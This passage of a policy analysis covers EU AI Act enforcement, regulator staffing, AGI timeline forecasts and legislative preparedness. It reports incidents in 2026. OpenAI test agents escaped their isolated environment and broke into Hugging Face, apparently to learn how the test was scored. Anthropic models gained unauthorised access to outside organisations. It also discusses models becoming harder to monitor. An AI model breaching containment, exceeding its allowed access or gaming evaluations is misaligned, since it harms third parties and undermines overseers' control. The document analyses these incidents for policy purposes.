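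Verification is a more serious problem, because a regulator that receives a summary has no independent way to check it and can't demand documents about a model it doesn't know exists. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, officials could ask developers for code, training data and weights, but the bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could fail to comply for years if it never released the model and nobody reported it.

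Large training runs are easier to detect than internal use of a model, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A law could therefore require a developer to register each model above a compute threshold when training begins, and to report when its staff start using the model to build others. Inspectors could compare those reports with the company's computer logs. The law would miss efficient models below the threshold, as the present rules do, but regulators would know which companies to inspect.

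Jurisdiction would remain a problem for the EU in particular, because most of the leading developers do their research elsewhere. Legislators could require any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe to disclose the more capable models it uses internally. This would need a new law, because disclosing a separate, unreleased model would be a new duty. The requirement would work as long as companies wanted European customers, but a developer that expected to gain more from its AGI's research than from those sales could stop selling in Europe.

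## Enforcement during the incidents of 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. By early December it had used only the mildest of those powers, requesting information. Developers had replied, but the Commission was still trying to find out how many such incidents there had been and whether any had affected Europe.

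### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part and judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

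Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes the access to a configuration error at Irregular, a testing partner, which gave the model a real internet connection instead of a simulated one.

Anthropic's case is closer to an ordinary engineering mistake, which a careful check of the test set-up would probably have prevented. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that engineers had built to contain them. This kind of failure is more worrying because an environment that contains one model may not contain a more capable one.

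### From information requests to fines

A company has to answer a formal request for information. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The next step up is an evaluation, in which the AI Office or independent experts test the model themselves. The Act allows this when a company's information is not enough to judge whether it complies, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission's draft procedural rules gave it access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules have applied since 10 August 2026. They also cover how the Commission selects experts and how it must treat a company it may fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations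 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can also require a developer to take corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can require measures to reduce risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern about systemic risk. More severely, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

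Fines are the last step in enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to use the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that are growing quickly. If that company's turnover tripled in a year, the maximum fine would be only 1% of its current turnover. A laboratory that earned nothing while it built an AGI would risk a fine of at most €15 million, probably much less than it had spent on training.

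The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in order. It can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives misleading information, or that refuses access to a model, without proving that the model was dangerous. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* reproduces the text that sets out these grounds. But even a simple case takes time, because the company may see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings.

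OpenAI's duties already applied at the time of the July attack, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August. EU law forbids penalties that were not in force at the time of the offence, so the company could argue that the Commission can't fine it for the attack. The Commission would have a better case if it found that the same weaknesses had continued after 2 August, or that a company had answered its questions misleadingly.

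### The AI Office's staff and scientific advisers

Published figures for the size of the AI Office seem to conflict, mainly because they count different groups at different times. In a parliamentary reply in June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, a Commission official said it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

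Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. This unit is almost certainly the AI safety team, counted slightly differently. Earlier descriptions put the office's total at more than 125, which is consistent with continued hiring.

Safety and compliance together have 72 people, about half the Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to these two teams, the total would be 110. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

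The safety unit's mix of skills matters as much as its size. Virkkunen replied that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those skills suited the incidents of 2026, but assessing a model that might help someone make a pathogen would require biologists.

The Scientific Panel can supply some of the missing expertise. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent members in June 2026 to renewable two-year terms. Besides sending alerts, they advise on how to classify and evaluate models. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, two of the Code's drafters.

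On 9 October, almost three months after the Hugging Face attack, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and self-improving AI. The panel's part-time advisers can interpret evidence for the Office, but they depend on others to collect it.

The Office has added other sources of evidence. The Brussels Times lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. An engineer who saw a test environment fail could now tell the Office without waiting for her employer to report it.

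### The Commission's response

Before August, the Commission could only ask developers to cooperate. OpenAI gave it access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting about Claude Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the office's powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

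The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. But Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and sent safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv is probably right about the safety questions, because Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with some of the other developers.

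The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

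On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

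Where the affected companies are based matters legally as well as politically, because a systemic risk under the Act must have a significant impact on the EU market. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so an attack that also hit a European company would give the Commission a stronger case.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who, in early December, expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are being tested. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

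The Commission announced no evaluation, order or fine in the four months between the July attack and its November questions. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its planned successor. In November the Commission was still asking about the summer's safeguards, while OpenAI was already testing newer models.

### Reliance on developers' own declarations

Virkkunen has presented the Act's existing duties as the way to deal with such incidents. In Lisbon in November, she said the Act already requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test their models and to monitor them after release.

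She overstated the first of these. The Act requires developers of upper-tier models to test them for weaknesses, but recital 114 lets them do so internally or through independent experts. The voluntary Code commits companies to using outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Outside testing also doesn't always make a model safer to handle, since Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests that involved an outside partner.

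She told reporters that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as required, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

An open letter to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, objects to this dependence on companies. Its signatories include two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argue that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. They also ask the Commission to follow up its requests with all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

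The letter also states that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. That may be true, but the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about it in November.

The complaint about self-declaration is well founded, but it combines two problems that need different remedies. The first is that a company may know about a danger and hide it. The Commission can fine a company for misleading answers, and whistleblowers can expose it. The second is that a company may not know about the danger. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack with its own agents, and did so after the victim had gone public. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach from when it learns that its model was involved. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore report a breach more than five days after it happened and still meet the deadline.

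The AI Office would need its own evidence to catch what a company has missed. Claims about compute are the easiest to check, given access to hardware records. Test results are harder to check, because someone has to rerun the tests with full access to the model. Neither check would have prevented the summer's incidents, because the failures were in the test environments. An inspector would have had to examine how each company isolated its agents and whether anyone was reading the logs.

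Virkkunen told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The principle is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to say less. The developers that publicly described their incidents are the ones now facing formal proceedings, and a competitor could conclude that silence is safer. Competition authorities have had the same problem with cartels, so they offer immunity or a lower fine to a company that confesses early. The Commission could similarly announce lower fines for developers that report incidents promptly and in full, and keep the highest fines for those that conceal them.

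Some developers would prefer companies to write more of the safety rules. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that fast-changing industry practice, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom", according to Borak's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (2026). Developers know the most about containing their own agents, but a regulator that already depends on companies for its facts would then also depend on them to set the standard.

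### What the first four months can show

Critics complained almost at once that Europe was responding too slowly. In July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack as "silence". As a complaint about enforcement, this was somewhat unfair because the Commission could not yet investigate, but the Commission could have commented publicly.

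SaferAI, a nonprofit, made a more useful demand when it and other organisations wrote to the Commission before August, asking it to use its new powers early and with confidence. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. By the start of November, three months in, the Commission had sent only information requests. Formal proceedings in January would still fall within Touzet's six months.

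This is not slow by the standards of EU enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. An AI case that opened in January 2027 and took as long would end in early 2029. A fine could still influence how companies behaved after that, but the models that caused the incident would be several generations old by then. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk without waiting for a fine, so the first such order will be better evidence of how fast the AI Act can work than the first fine.

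The record so far suggests that the largest developers answer the Commission's formal questions, and that voluntary cooperation had not given it enough information. It is too early to know whether fines deter anyone. Nobody outside the Commission knows how thorough the replies were, and no court has ruled on the disputed parts of the Act. The Act's duties don't yet apply to models released before August 2025.

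The incidents were also an easy test in one respect, because Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it. If a model deceived its developer, or gave one customer dangerous help with a pathogen, there might be no victim to raise the alarm until much later. Touzet warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control because they had produced no visible "warning shot". Loss of control soon produced one, but her warning about biological risks still applies.

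### Pressure from the United States

Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump treats EU fines on American technology companies as attacks on the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to raise tensions further.

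A fine of €600 million may be worth imposing if the only consequence is a lawsuit, but not if the United States retaliates with tariffs on European cars. Still, the Google fine suggests that the Commission will act despite such pressure. There is no public evidence that American threats delayed the AI cases. An ordinary explanation for the delay is that the companies replied only on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, though no larger outlet appears to have confirmed that date.

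The American government can also decide which models leave the country. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June 2026 to comply with a US national security order, and that Virkkunen protested that Europe was "not a security risk". Such orders weaken the EU's threat of market restriction, because a developer loses nothing when the EU bans a model that the US has already kept out of Europe. A company could also face a Commission demand for access to its weights and an American order that forbids it.

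American politics may become less hostile to enforcement. Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that several US states were investigating too, which makes it harder to portray an EU case as an attack on American industry. After the November elections, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, which Virkkunen is pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The open letter asks EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Von der Leyen sees an opportunity for talks with the new Congress, but she expects them to take time.

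## How the laws fare if general intelligence arrives by 2036

Forecasters disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2036. If it does, the laws are best suited to an AGI that a large company trains with a lot of compute and sells in Europe. They are least suited to one that a developer keeps for internal use, or that someone builds cheaply or from many cooperating agents. A later arrival would give legislators more time to close these gaps.

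### The spread of forecasts

The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" as of 26 July 2026. A weakly general system has to pass tests that include school mathematics and an old video game. The first general system must also show skill with a robot, such as by assembling a model car. Negele and colleagues report that in late 2024 the site's users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, under a definition that included robotics. The users' forecast has therefore become slightly later, even though models have improved a great deal since.

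The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. An expert who gave both median answers, 80% and 2050, would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

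The institute's definition requires an AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation where AI lags could delay the date by years. A system that matched ordinary people at most cognitive work would meet the broader definition long before this one. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

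The shortest timelines come from people who expect AI to automate AI research. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over that research during 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target and not a forecast. A system that does AI research well might still be poor at law or accounting, but it could help build one that is good at both.

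The case for short timelines became stronger on 5 November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the study's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that estimate too. Epoch AI's index had shown steady progress over the same months, but METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released.

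Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year's acceleration at one company is weak evidence for that timeline. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

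General intelligence is more likely than not to arrive by 2036 according to the Metaculus forecast, but unlikely to according to the institute's median forecast. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of general intelligence, and no accepted method can settle the rest.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Many of the forecasts that predict an earlier arrival rely on METR's time horizon. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

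A model with a horizon of 16 hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. It may need only minutes for each, but it fails the other half, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace someone for two working days. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, a model with no help and no chance to correct mistakes would finish about 3% of such projects.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but it has grown faster since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate. The AI Futures Project estimates a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

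METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A horizon is hard to estimate when few tasks are long enough that the best models fail them. With only five tasks of the right length, one more success would raise a model's score on them from 40% to 60%. If a model passed nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate fell to 50% would be beyond the longest task, and METR would have to guess it. Adding longer tasks is expensive because the direct way to measure how long one takes is to pay a specialist to complete it, which could mean a week of work.

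METR has since extended its set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimates some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. These estimates are weaker evidence than timed attempts. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

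If a model's horizon is now 40 hours, it must double between five and six more times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. That would take until about October 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or early 2030 if it doubles every seven.

A one-year horizon may well fall short of AGI. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

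Company data also suggest slower progress than forecast. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. It finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

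Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so the two findings don't directly conflict. METR cautioned that its figure for Anthropic is based on tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. AI seems to be advancing very quickly on easily checked work and less quickly on other work, and AGI requires both kinds.

### Legal time and technical time

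The AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force. METR's horizon was doubling about every seven months during that period, which amounts to a roughly 48-fold increase. The Omnibus took about eight months, in which the horizon would have grown about fourfold at the newer pace of one doubling every four months.

| Procedure | Approximate time | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 4-month doubling |
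|---|---|---|---|
| The Omnibus | 8 months | 2.2-fold | 4-fold |
| A delegated act, including drafting | 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| California's frontier law, from first bill to application | 23 months | 10-fold | 54-fold |
| The original AI Act | 39 months | 48-fold | 860-fold |

The last figure assumes that the fastest pace on record continues for more than three years, so it is not a prediction. Doubling a model's horizon also doesn't make it twice as dangerous.

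A law also doesn't need an amendment each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles. A developer's duty to assess systemic risk applies without rewording whether a model can work for an hour or a month. Delay in amending a law does the most damage where the law contains a number, a list or a specified test, because these can go out of date while the duty itself stays sound. Delay also matters when legislators discover that they need a new safeguard.

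During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had confirmed that standards and guidelines were available, as Mandarà and Gogni explain in *Digital Omnibus On AI*. Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the final law has them. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent the Commission from postponing the rules indefinitely, but they don't change if AI advances faster than expected.

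### Four ways AGI could arrive

The date of arrival determines which instruments are available, and the route determines whether the law covers the system at all.

| Arrival | Instruments that could act in time | First provision likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 or 2028 | Information requests, evaluations, orders to reduce risk or restrict a model, new guidelines, state reporting rules | "Placing on the market" as the trigger for model duties |
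| Gradually in the early 2030s | All of these, plus delegated acts, a revised Code and amendments after the 2029 review | Classification of high-risk systems by intended purpose |
| Near 2036 | All of these, plus a completely new law | The 10^25 FLOP threshold, if nobody has changed it |
| With little training compute | Scientific Panel alerts, designation, a lower threshold | The presumption based on compute |
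| Through many cooperating agents | Duties on the underlying models, new guidelines | The definition of a model |

### Arrival in 2027 or 2028

If OpenAI meets its target in March 2028 with a system that also matches people at most other cognitive work, that system would arrive 17 months before the first full review of the AI Act, due in August 2029. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 19-fold between the two dates.

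If OpenAI sold the system in the EU, every duty in the Act's upper tier would apply, because it would be a general-purpose model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. If only OpenAI's staff used it, the AI Office would have to rely on a disputed reading of recital 97 to apply the Act. A developer might want to keep such a system private at first, because its most valuable use could be to build the next one, so the market trigger would probably fail before anything else.

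The duties would cover the most dangerous risks fairly well, because signatories to the Code of Practice already have to assess loss of control and cyber offence. Workers would have much weaker protection, because the rules on recruitment and similar uses would be only three months old. The rules for AI in regulated products would not start until August.

Nobody would have time to write new duties after general intelligence arrived. An AGI licence that the Commission proposed in March 2028 could take effect that November if it moved as quickly as the Omnibus, or in June 2031 if it took as long as the original Act. The Commission would have to rely on its existing powers, which are considerable. However, the AI Office has only about 38 people in its safety unit, and in its first four months of enforcement the Office only asked questions.

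The most useful step would be for the Commission to publish guidelines explaining when internal use of an upper-tier model triggers the duties. It could do this in 2027; the 2025 guidelines took about three months. A court might later disagree with the new guidelines, but developers would at least know what the AI Office expected of them.

California and New York would be better able to learn about an unreleased AGI, and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that California requires might reveal it within three months. California's Office of Emergency Services could not order the developer to stop, so legislators would have to pass an urgency statute to do so.

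### Gradual arrival in the early 2030s

In this scenario, AGI would have no clear arrival date. General assistants would take over a growing share of each office job between 2030 and 2033, and experts would still be arguing about what counts as AGI when the assistants were already doing most of the work.

Classification by intended purpose would probably fail first. A bank's assistant might write letters to customers in 2030, draft loan decisions in 2031 and make most of them by 2032, with an employee clicking "approve". Checking whether people can afford a loan is a high-risk use, but the developer sold a general assistant, and the bank never decided to install a credit-scoring system. Article 25 would make the bank responsible if it had deliberately changed the assistant's purpose, but here the purpose changed gradually.

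The law's reach would be less of a problem at first. If the first AGI took 10^27 FLOP to train in 2031, and the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold each year, another developer could match it with less than the 10^25 threshold after a little over four years. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, this would take about two and a half years. The Commission could lower the threshold well before then.

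There appears to be enough time to amend the AI Act before 2036. Its 2029 review comes shortly after the European elections due that June, and the next Commission could propose amendments in 2030. Even if they took as long as the original Act, they would be in force by 2033 or early 2034.

Gradual change gives legislators no deadline like the one that sped up the Omnibus. By the time the effects of leaving loan decisions to software are obvious, a bank may no longer have the staff to make those decisions itself. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. A capability trigger written into the law in 2030 could help, provided legislators agreed on the test before the argument about AGI became urgent.

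### Arrival near 2036

Of all the scenarios, this one gives the law the best chance of fitting the risks. By 2036 the Commission will have completed two full reviews, and EU legislators will have had time to replace the Act entirely. Ten years of incident reports should also show which risks developers overlooked, and evaluators may have better tests for deception and loss of control.

An unchanged compute threshold would be almost meaningless by 2036. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10^20 ten years later. At 1.8-fold a year, the slowest rate Ho and colleagues considered plausible, it would still take only about 2.8 × 10^22. The first AGI would probably exceed 10^25 anyway, but so might thousands of ordinary models, so the AI Office would learn little from knowing that a model had crossed the threshold. The Commission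 can fix this by delegated act and has enough time to do so, so a failure to act would be due to neglect.

A more serious danger is that the law might be weaker by 2036 than it is now. EU negotiators agreed in the Omnibus to move machinery from the AI Act to that sector's own rules, after lobbying by companies including Siemens and ASML, according to Lider's *Europa već mijenja svoj povijesni zakon o umjetnoj inteligenciji*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a first step toward fragmented regulation. Cars were already outside most of the Act, under their own approval rules. If medical devices followed machinery, a single AGI could work in a factory, a clinic and a vehicle under three different sets of rules. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models would still cover the AGI itself, which would limit the damage as long as legislators left that chapter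 alone.

A decade in which no model caused a catastrophe could make even that harder. Developers would have a good argument that the strictest duties were unnecessary, and nobody could easily show whether those duties had prevented a catastrophe.

### Arrival with little compute or through many agents

The laws do worst if AGI arrives by an unexpected route, especially if it arrives early. Xavier, too, expects rules tied only to the scale of training to be incomplete.

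If a small company trained an AGI in 2030 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have to prepare documentation but would not have to notify the Commission or assess systemic risk. The Scientific Panel might send an alert soon after release, and the Commission could then designate the model. The process could take weeks instead of months if the AI Office gave it priority. If the company never released the model, the panel would not know to send an alert.

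The American laws would do worse in this case. Their compute threshold is ten times higher, and no state agency can designate a model that falls below it. An AGI trained with less compute than the threshold would stay outside California's and New York's frontier AI laws until legislators amended them.

The model chapter has no category for a team that combines agents from several developers. When about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office knew whom to question because one company had built both the agents and the environment they escaped from. If a start-up combined agents from three developers into a team that could run a whole company, perhaps none of the three would have tested its model alongside the other two.

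The Commission could issue new guidelines asking developers to test how their models behave when working together in large teams. This would fit the existing duty to assess systemic risk, and developers could do some of the testing before release. The EU would probably need to amend the Act to put duties on the start-up itself.

Neither version of this scenario is the most likely. The leading developers still spend more on training each year, and most agents run on large models that the law already covers. But companies already use many agents together, so an AGI that arrives in 2028 or 2032 may well consist partly of cooperating agents.

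### If AGI does not arrive

Legislators could also tighten the rules to prepare for an AGI that never arrives. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes five futures for AI, from one in which systems automate their own development to a "Plateau", in which progress continues with diminishing returns. It warns that a policy essential in one future can be harmful in another.

If the EU required a licence for every model above 10^25 FLOP and took six months to decide each application, European hospitals and factories would always be using models at least six months old. Licensing would add little safety if AI levelled off. If 200 models a year needed a licence and each took ten weeks of one person's time, the AI Office would need about 45 full-time staff for licensing alone, more than its whole safety unit has now.

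Pressure against new regulatory burdens is already strong. On 30 November 2026, von der Leyen's adviser Jim Hagemann Snabe gave her a blueprint for industrial AI. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that he had been due to deliver it in March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was developing so quickly. In it, Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to speed up its use of AI and asks for simpler rules, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. By the blueprint's count, 59 of the most advanced models come from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the United Kingdom.

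Those numbers don't show that regulation caused the gap. European companies also have less capital, with only 6% of global venture funding for AI in 2023, according to CFG. The strictest duties in the AI Act fall mainly on American developers. They would affect a European factory indirectly, if a developer released its models later in Europe or not at all.

The reverse case therefore counts against only some kinds of preparation. Negele and colleagues argue that capacity built for a fast arrival would still be useful if progress slowed, while a Europe that prepared only for slow progress would be dangerously exposed to a fast arrival. This is convincing for inspectors, test facilities and reporting channels, which would be useful against the misuse of ordinary models, but much less so for licences and pauses, whose drawbacks last as long as they are in force.

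CFG's list of 20 policies that its evaluators expected to do well in all five futures reflects this difference. Only seven are purely legislative, while nine are funding or investment and four combine the two. The most urgent include AI safety research and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The selection depends on the evaluators' judgement, but a government is unlikely to regret hiring people who understand AI.

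Commission President von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September 2026 that frontier AI development should slow down, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). In the same speech she called for AI on factory floors and hospital wards. These aims are compatible if the slowdown applies to research on self-improving AI, but conflict if it applies to the general models that factories and hospitals rely on. Trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* reports that Germany's digital ministry has already rejected a halt to AI development in Europe as unworkable.

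### Plans for law and crisis response

The RAND Europe and CFG study by Negele and colleagues recommends that the President of the Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report", and does not propose amendments to the AI Act. The report would ideally be finished within six months and presented to national leaders at a dedicated meeting. A politically prominent author would lead a small team, which could hire the best available experts without balancing nationalities and pay them several times normal EU salaries.

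One of the report's three tasks would be to work out how institutions can cope with rapid change, including how they can make decisions fast enough to respond to large AI accidents or loss of control. The division of powers could make this particularly difficult. The Council can change AI rules by qualified majority, but taxes and parts of the budget need unanimity, and defence and intelligence remain largely national. During an AI emergency, the Commission might be able to restrict a model quickly while a single government blocked the money to deal with the damage. The report would therefore have to specify who is responsible for each task and when it must be done.

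Negele and colleagues propose a report on AGI modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They raise the objection that Europe needs action, not another report. A year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations (11.2%). Negele and colleagues reply that mistakes would be very expensive and that AGI affects too many policies for each department to plan alone.

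The six months are easy to defend, since a bad law could take years to correct. The low rate of implementation is more worrying, though it is a harsh measure because many of Draghi's proposals needed legislation that no one could finish in a year. A similar delay would still ruin a plan for AGI in 2028. The Commission could reduce the risk by starting with measures that need no new law, such as the guidelines on internal use.

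*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) calls for far-reaching action to begin in 2026. It lists AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control among the threats to Europe. Its contributors include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager.

The strategy recommends that governments include AI threats in their crisis preparedness plans, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). It also recommends protecting critical infrastructure against AI and bringing frontier expertise and technology into EU institutions, as Krone's *Experten-Papier* reports. These measures don't depend on AGI existing or on a court defining it. For example, a hospital network that can keep working after an AI-assisted attack is useful even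 if AI levels off.

Under the larger part of the plan, Europe would commit €100 billion and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors to raise its share of global computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, notes that global capacity will keep growing in the meantime. If it grew fourfold, Europe would need 12 times its present capacity to reach 15%. The plan would be expensive if it failed. Even if it succeeded, it would not close any gap in the AI Act, although the AI Office could more easily run large evaluations on computers in Europe.

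The strategy also suggests that willing member states gain leverage from Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all ASML's machines for making advanced chips. This could matter for enforcement if a foreign developer kept its AGI out of Europe, because a sales ban would then not deter it. But Negele and colleagues point out that ASML depends on American technology and falls partly under American export rules. Using this leverage against the United States could also endanger Europe's security guarantees and its supply of cloud services and energy.

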